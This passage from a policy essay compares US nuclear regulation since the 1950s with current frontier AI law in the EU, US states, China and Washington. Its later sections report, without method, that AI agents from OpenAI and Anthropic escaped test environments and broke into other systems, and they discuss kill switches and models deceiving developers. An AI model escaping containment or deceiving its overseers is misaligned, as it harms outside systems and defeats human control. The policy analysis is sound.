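The two duties came into conflict within two years. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. Engineers had little experience with the design. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, concluded that nobody knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there safely. In June, while the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to show the committee's report to the governor of Michigan, and on 2 August it granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

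Companies also wanted protection from lawsuits. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than any other American industry could get but too little for a serious accident. A General Electric executive told Congress in 1957 that the company would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government provided more. The Price-Anderson Act of that year added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability. Senator Clinton Anderson had chosen the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily. An AEC study published the same year put the property damage from the worst accident at up to $7 billion, so the combined $560 million would have covered 8% of that damage.

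In return, Anderson won three reforms that the AEC disliked: the safety committee became a statutory body, its reports became public, and every reactor application required a public hearing. The AEC accepted them because it badly wanted the insurance. Legislators could make a similar bargain with OpenAI, which wants a federal law that overrides state laws.

The conflict became more dangerous as reactors grew. A utility ordered the Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey in 1963, and it began operating in 1969. In between, the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors. Experts realised that the core of a large reactor might melt through its containment building if the emergency cooling failed. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, which differed from a real reactor in many ways, about 90% of the emergency water escaped without reaching the simulated core. The AEC withheld the results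 even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It was under pressure to license plants faster and was seeking support for breeder reactors, to which it had already diverted money from safety research.

By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which became the regulator. After the Arab oil embargo, President Nixon also hoped that a separate agency would license plants faster. President Ford signed the law dividing the Atomic Energy Commission on 11 October 1974, and the NRC opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Congressional staff had considered a split in the 1950s but rejected it, mainly because there were too few qualified people to staff a separate regulator. Governments short of AI experts may be tempted to make the same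 argument.

### Permission to build, then permission to run

Most American reactors went through the two rounds of licensing described in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. The company first submits a safety analysis report covering the design, the site and what would happen in a range of hypothetical accidents. NRC staff check the report against the regulations, an advisory committee reviews it separately, and the agency studies the environmental effects. After a public hearing, the NRC decides whether to grant a construction permit. Once the design is final, the company submits a second safety analysis for review, along with its operating and emergency procedures. The company can load fuel only after it receives an operating licence.

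Licensing in two rounds let companies start building before engineers had answered every safety question, but it also meant a company could spend heavily on a plant that never went into service. The Shoreham plant on Long Island received its construction permit in 1973 and cost more than $5 billion. New York State refused to help plan for an evacuation, and the owner eventually agreed not to operate it.

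Since 1989 a company has been able to apply for a combined licence to build and operate a reactor. The company must supply nearly all the detail at the start, and the licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. The NRC checks the results before the company loads fuel. A manufacturer can also have a standard design certified for 15 years, so that the NRC does not have to review the same questions again at every site.

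A combined licence works only if the regulator can specify in advance what makes a plant safe. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission could not do this, so it judged each application separately. Frontier AI is at a similar stage because its tests are still changing.

An operating licence lasts up to 40 years. Congress based this limit on how coal and oil plants were financed, not on an engineering study. The NRC can renew the licence for another 20 years and can shut a plant down at any time.

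The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at the plants. They used to travel from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site, as GAO (1979) reported. After a two-year trial, the NRC sent 20 resident inspectors to plants in 1978. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* notes that every operating site had at least one by 1981. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on NRC Resident Inspectors Program*, each plant now has at least two, who visit the control room, read the operators' logs and watch them at work. They also take complaints from employees and sometimes inspect at night or on weekends. The NRC has usually moved inspectors to another site after seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

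Inspectors on site can still miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. Resident inspectors had seen some of the signs, such as filters clogged with rust, but had not followed them up. NRC managers had also let the plant delay an inspection shutdown by about six weeks. The agency's inspector general concluded that the managers had given too much weight to the owner's costs.

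### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water poured out of the reactor. The instruments did not make this clear to the operators, who cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, less than 20 curies escaped. Two decades of health studies found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. But about 144,000 people left their homes, and for the first time a poll found more Americans against building new reactors than in favour.

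The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant 18 months earlier. The operators there recognised the problem in time, but nobody made sure that other plants learned from it. United's warning had similarly failed to reach TWA in 1974.

Regulators had also concentrated on the wrong accident, assuming that a reactor would most likely lose its coolant through a break in a large pipe. A 1975 study under the engineer Norman Rasmussen tried to calculate the odds of a severe accident by tracing how small failures could combine. It identified small leaks and human error as important dangers, but its summary stressed how low the overall risk was. Critics attacked the numbers, and the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary two months before Three Mile Island. The study was more useful for showing which failures to look for than for estimating the total risk, and the same may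 prove true of risk estimates for AI.

After the accident the NRC granted no full-power operating licences until August 1980, then licensed more than 40 reactors over the next nine years. It also tightened the training and licensing of operators, began analysing malfunctions across all plants, and required evacuation plans for the area within ten miles of each one.

In December 1979 the utilities themselves founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs an American nuclear plant belongs to it. About every two years a team that includes staff from other companies spends a couple of weeks at each plant, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them at a yearly meeting of the chief executives, so those whose plants did badly have to face colleagues who know it.

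According to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), this mattered to the utilities because they believed that a serious accident at the worst plant could close all the others. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, quote an industry saying, "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere". Since 1975 this has also been true financially, because all reactor owners must contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the maximum contribution at $165.9 million per reactor and the total cover at about $16.3 billion. Most utilities had local monopolies at the time, so they did not lose customers by helping another company run a safer plant.

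INPO also needed the regulator. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. This suggests that operations improved a great deal, and a plant that seldom breaks down is usually safer. INPO contributed to the improvement, as did the NRC's new rules, longer experience and the sale of many plants to specialised companies.

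### Did regulation strangle the industry?

Walker and Wellock compare two plants in New England. Yankee Rowe took four years from application to operating licence and cost about $39 million for 175 megawatts. Seabrook, which received its licence in 1990, took 17 years and cost over $6 billion for 1,150 megawatts. Yankee Rowe therefore cost about $220 per kilowatt and Seabrook more than $5,200, roughly five times as much after adjusting for inflation. The NRC received no applications to build new reactors for decades after 1978, and critics blame the agency.

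Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries for *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). They used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. For American reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident, costs rose from $600–900 to $1,800–2,500 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Reactors still under construction at the time of the accident cost between $1,800 and $11,000 per kilowatt. Costs rose much less in several other countries, and in South Korea they fell.

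The increase therefore began before the Three Mile Island accident, so the rules that followed cannot have started it. Earlier rules could have, since the AEC was also adding requirements in those years. South Korea regulated its reactors too, but it built similar designs repeatedly, while American utilities kept ordering different and larger ones. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected in 2017 that overnight costs leave out the cost of delay and that nobody had independently audited the Korean figures. The first objection matters more here, because delay is a large part of what critics blame on the regulators.

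In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined American costs item by item. They attributed more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of a containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. At recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. These findings weaken the case against regulators but don't refute it, because a rule that changes halfway through construction also creates more work for supervisors.

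Slower growth in demand and higher interest rates explain much of the rest. Americans' use of electricity grew by about 7% a year before 1973 and by less than half that afterwards, so utilities needed fewer new plants of any kind. Interest rates also rose sharply. A company that borrowed $1 billion at 15% and could not sell power for five years would owe about $2 billion. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

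A shortage of regulators also caused delays. From 1965 to 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600% while its regulatory staff grew by 50%, so each employee had almost five times as much work. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months.

The newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, had a combined licence from the start. The NRC granted it in 2012, after about four years. The owners then needed more than 11 years to finish the first reactor, and the two reactors cost about $35 billion instead of the expected $14 billion. Westinghouse, which designed them, went bankrupt during construction.

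When nuclear plants were not built, for whatever reason, utilities burned coal instead and people breathed the smoke. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that air pollution from European coal plants killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal would kill about 190 people annually. Over 21 years, that would be about 4,000 deaths, as many as a group of United Nations agencies projected would eventually occur among the people most exposed to radiation from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Other estimates for Chernobyl are several times higher.

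Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide since 1971. Peter Lang estimated in 2017 that the industry's lost growth had caused up to 9.5 million deaths. Lang assumed that costs would have kept falling and construction would have kept accelerating for decades, but the American record even before 1979 makes that doubtful. Regulation also caused only part of the lost growth, and looser rules might have led to an accident that ended the industry sooner. Still, even a small share of these numbers would far exceed the known deaths from American reactor accidents.

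### Loosening the rules, 2024 to 2026

*Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues) shows that attempts to reform the NRC go back almost to its founding. The latest attempt began with the ADVANCE Act, signed on 9 July 2024, which called for more efficient licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2025). The Act also required the NRC to add to its mission statement that it should not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

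President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025 was much more forceful. It required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and set a goal of quadrupling US nuclear capacity by 2050. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. That brings back part of the double duty Congress ended in 1974. Three weeks after the order, Trump fired one of the NRC's five commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

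The NRC finished its first major reactor rule under the order on 22 October 2026, less than seven months after proposing it. Companies may now support their applications with data from reactors that the energy and defence departments have tested (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). They must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences that could affect safety. Another rule that month set a target of about a year for most contested licensing hearings. The agency has also proposed much larger changes, including a 553-page licensing overhaul (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026) and a September proposal that extends to the oversight of existing plants (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026).

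In November the NRC narrowed the work of its outside safety committee to novel or safety-significant issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The NRC says this will focus the experts where they are most useful. But in the 1960s the committee was the first to warn that a melting core could break through its containment. An agency working to an 18-month deadline might not have called that danger novel, because it came from enlarging a familiar design.

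### What carries over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern weapons and treaties, while a newer group covers safety rules within one country. Recommendations in that group include compulsory incident reporting, liability rules modelled on nuclear law, and a single outside regulator with deep technical expertise.

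Part of the nuclear liability system could apply to AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that nuclear insurers work hard to price the risk of each site, which gives owners a reason to reduce it. If five frontier developers had to match the nuclear industry's pool, each would owe more than $3 billion after a catastrophe at any one of them, so each would have a reason to watch the others closely. But *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident. Investigators can also trace radiation to a reactor more easily than a cyberattack to a particular model. A cap on liability leaves victims or taxpayers to bear any losses above it. In 2016 Japan's government estimated compensation for the Fukushima accident at ¥7.9 trillion, then about $70 billion, or more than four times the American cap.

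Resident inspectors suit AI well, because a model can do harm before its release. Proposals to place evaluators inside AI companies rest on the same idea. Judging by Davis-Besse, such inspectors would need the time and skill to pursue what they notice, and superiors willing to act on it. Moving them regularly between companies would be harder than moving inspectors between nuclear plants, since an inspector who went from OpenAI to Anthropic would know a rival's secrets. An industry body like INPO is also less promising for AI, because a developer might gain customers from a competitor's accident unless the public or the government turned against the whole industry.

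The AEC's history suggests that an AI regulator should be separate from any agency that promotes the industry. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. Giving CAISI a veto over new models without separating it from that department would repeat the arrangement of 1954. But the 2025 order shows that a president can still push even an independent regulator back towards promotion.

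Controls on materials are harder to apply to AI. Reactors need uranium, which is radioactive and can be enriched in only a few places. Hatz finds that many scholars see advanced chips as the nearest equivalent, since only a few companies make them. But chips can't be detected by radiation, and controlling them does not stop a thief from copying a finished model. A reactor also stays at a known site for 40 years, whereas a frontier model may run in dozens of data centres and be obsolete within a year.

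Another difference is that the AEC had already built and run reactors for years when Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, and its laboratory staff knew more about reactors than the applicants did. AI companies developed their technology largely without the government, so a new regulator would start out knowing less than the companies it oversees.

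## The limits now placed on AI developers

No American or European law requires a developer to get official approval before it trains or releases a frontier model. As of December 2026, the binding rules mostly require these companies to test their models, report problems and describe both truthfully. The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments, although officials have more influence over releases than the written commitments suggest.

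| Authority | What a developer must do | Who checks | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Test the largest models, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sales |
| California | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models, internal use and incidents | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
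| New York (from 1 January 2027) | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| China | Pass a security assessment and file the model before offering it to the public | The Cyberspace Administration | A warning, suspension of the service, or fines under other laws |
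| South Korea | Assess and reduce the risks of the largest models | The science ministry | Up to 30 million won, about $20,000, after a grace period |
| US federal government | Nothing specific to frontier AI; early access and audits are voluntary | The National Security Agency (NSA), CAISI, and auditors the companies hire | No penalty under the order or the accord |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets two levels of duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. Every developer must document how it built its model, give other businesses the information they need to build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive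 body, within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. A developer that signs it agrees to write a safety framework and give the Commission a report on each of its largest models at release. The code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, and ten for a death. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

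The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require a developer to fix, restrict or withdraw a model. These powers are much weaker than the drug regulators' veto, because a developer can release its model first and the Commission has to find any problems afterwards.

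The fines are large enough to influence developers. If a company could earn an extra 100 million by skipping tests and releasing a model early, and regulators would catch it half the time, a fine would have to exceed 200 million to deter it. The EU can impose a fine that large on any company with a turnover above about 6.7 billion. California would have to prove 200 separate violations to fine a company that much.

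The Act is weakest on internal use. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and its preamble also excludes models that a company uses only for certain internal purposes. But the article on systemic risk requires developers to address risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use.

The Commission may soon have to settle what this means. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and broken into other systems. The Commission had reportedly asked them by mid-October how they test and contain their models, and some lawyers replied that the research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. That argument is stronger for a model not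 yet on sale than for one already on sale in Europe. If it also holds for models on sale, the strictest frontier AI law outside China does not cover the kind of accident that has caused the most alarm.

### California, New York and other states

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047. It took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must do the following:

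- Publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- Publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model.
- Send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

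The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger.

Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework, and no state official tests its models. The state can sue a company that violates its framework or makes false statements about it. This gives previously voluntary frameworks some legal force, but a company can still loosen its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic could therefore legally drop its pledge to pause.

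The definition of a critical incident has much the same gap as the definition Anthropic proposed. A break-in that hurts nobody may not count unless the model deceived its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that weakened New York's RAISE Act before she signed it in December 2025. The version that the legislature passed that June would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Her changes removed the prohibition, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the text close to that of California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and added an office to oversee the developers.

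Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency laws stay useful as AI develops, because they require developers to publish their tests without specifying which tests to run. However, a company that honestly reports a serious risk and follows a weak framework complies with the law. How much officials learn will also depend on how they use their powers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

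Massachusetts could go further by requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Its Senate voted for this requirement in July as part of an economic development bill, but the House version does not include it. Negotiators from the two chambers have been working on the bill since 30 July (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The bill will fail if they do not agree by 5 January.

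### China and South Korea

China is the only major AI power that requires a government check before a model reaches the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose chatbot or other generative service could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials examine the filing and may test the model themselves, and the company cannot launch until they accept it. By the end of March 2025 they had accepted 346 services.

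A national standard specifies the tests. Companies write at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, most of which concern forbidden political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct or violations of people's rights. They then put a random sample of at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer, and answer nearly all of a third set, so that companies can't pass by making it refuse everything.

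These pass marks make sense for offensive remarks but not for catastrophic risks, since a model that helped with one in twenty requests for a biological weapon would be extremely dangerous. The rules also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Chinese system shows that a government can check hundreds of AI services before launch, but not that such checks prevent the disasters that worry Western regulators. Critics of licensing can also cite it as a good example of officials using product approval to control speech.

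South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and to report the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is trivial for a frontier developer, and the government promised to impose no fines for at least the first year.

### Washington's voluntary system

The federal government spent much of 2025 trying to stop states from regulating AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes this to fear that regulation would hold back the industry. That December, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The government's attitude changed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among officials who had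 spent months dismissing national security risks from AI.

The first result was an order that Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to set up a process with three stages:

1. The NSA measures a model's hacking ability with classified tests, and its director decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
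2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen important computer systems.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The process covers only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance before release.

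On 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the bill directly to the break-ins. The bill would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their models, report incidents and keep records that investigators could use. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu noted that no law guarantees that the companies can shut down their own systems.

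A broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, appeared in the House on the same day, but it was not a response to the incident. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had taken it from a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They turned part of the draft into a bill in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls fast for Congress on any subject. This was the situation Kingdon described, with a problem in the news and a proposal ready, but neither bill became law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by 17 September House committees had approved 11 AI bills and none had reached the floor.

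Senators from both parties were meanwhile discussing a bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in court. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would override state laws, and that the negotiators disagreed about who should test the models and had published no text. Senator Bernie Sanders helped introduce the most drastic proposal on 23 September. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that it would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry.

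The White House chose another set of voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

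The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines that it had agreed with the companies:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Create a team inside the company to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
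| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying |

The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. But the commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies also have to hire auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due, so at first the auditors may have little to check the companies against except their existing frameworks.

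### Is there already an approval system?

Some observers think the government in effect approves models before release, although the June order says it does not. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a new Senate bill requiring such approval would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

The events of June help explain the disagreement. Neither the request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 nor the order that led Anthropic to disable two models relied on a licensing law. A company that has seen this happen has good reason to give the government early access and to wait if officials object, even though the order does not require it to do either. Many of these companies also want government contracts, and the Pentagon has already used its "supply chain risk" label to punish a developer that refused its terms.

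Calling this approval regulation would still be misleading. A drug company knows what evidence it must supply and roughly when the FDA will decide, and it can challenge a refusal in court. The June order sets no standard that a model must meet, and its tests are classified. It doesn't specify what happens if officials object, and it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

The current limits amount to informal clearance, backed by powers that Congress created for other purposes. This approach can be quick, and it let officials act on Mythos-class models without waiting years for a statute. But it depends on who holds office and how much they care about a particular risk, so neither the public nor developers can count on officials to stop dangerous models and leave safe ones alone.

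### The testing centre and the White House

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, is the civilian agency with the most experience testing frontier models. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. In theory, technical staff, not politicians, produce its findings.

The centre's independence came into question in the autumn. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that centre officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 8 November 2026). Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed an earlier report by The Information that described a more formal change. Three senior officials would move to the White House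 and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to that report. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help run the centre.

Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or suppress findings that would embarrass the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both are possible, and neither account cites a changed result. But outsiders would struggle to detect one, because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, Congress began asking why. The Atomic Energy Commission likewise withheld bad test results while it was promoting reactors.

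The centre is also small and unstable. Its director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now its acting director. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. If each expert cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the budget would cover 40 people, or about eight for each of the five or so frontier developers, with nothing left for computing. A law that gave the centre real powers would also have to give it far more money.

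### The bills before Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The last column of the table covers a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October.

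| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Outside evaluators who certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The government | The government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | Approval required before release | Set by the government | The department could not set any |
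| Internal use | July text counts risks from development and use | Approval applies to release | Tests come before internal use too | A court could block use as well as release |
| State laws | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Overrides several kinds |

The SAFE AI draft is the strictest, and the only one that Hashim and colleagues describe as dealing directly with AI that improves AI. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or how much computing and other resources go into them, and require a set level of human oversight. CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft also goes furthest on liability, because it would make developers pay when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. If an escaped agent broke into a company's systems, the company would have a clear claim against the developer.

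The draft's sponsors also want fines and the power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months.

MONITOR comes closest to drug regulation, but a veto at release comes too late to prevent accidents during testing. FRONTIER asks less of companies. Its July version already used California's thresholds for a catastrophe and applied them to the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Without binding standards, though, a regulator would have little basis for telling a company that its model was too dangerous.

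#### The fight over state laws

The treatment of the states changed most between July and December. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought this clause would make it do more harm than good. The July FRONTIER Act kept a narrower version of the clause. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Scott Peters, a Democrat who supported the July act, welcomed uniform rules in place of fifty different sets.

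By December none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws. The change may reduce political support. Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version, is not formally sponsoring the revised one, although Trahan says they are still talking. SAFE AI is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah, who wants states to be free to write their own safeguards.

None of the bills is likely to pass in its present form. A new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. The sponsors will have to start again, with Democrats in control.

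#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill surprised people who had believed the company's public statements. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe involving a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports an objection from Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

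The evaluators would also be in a weak position. They would register with the department without having to meet any official standard. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. Steamboat inspectors did much the same after 1838. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the department would then have to build its own case.

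The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, and bar state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop, though he praises its provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

The court requirement can be read more sympathetically as a protection against officials with a grudge. The Pentagon and the Commerce Department had both acted against Anthropic that year, and review by a judge is a sensible safeguard. But a law can provide that protection by letting a company appeal after the government has blocked a model, as the Senate negotiators proposed. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could stay in use during the court case, and an imminent danger might cause harm before the case ended.

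After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise its wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's November proposals were much closer to what the critics wanted. A company's public essays are evidently a poor guide to the text it gives legislators, and neither commits the company to a position when Congress votes.

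### Older laws

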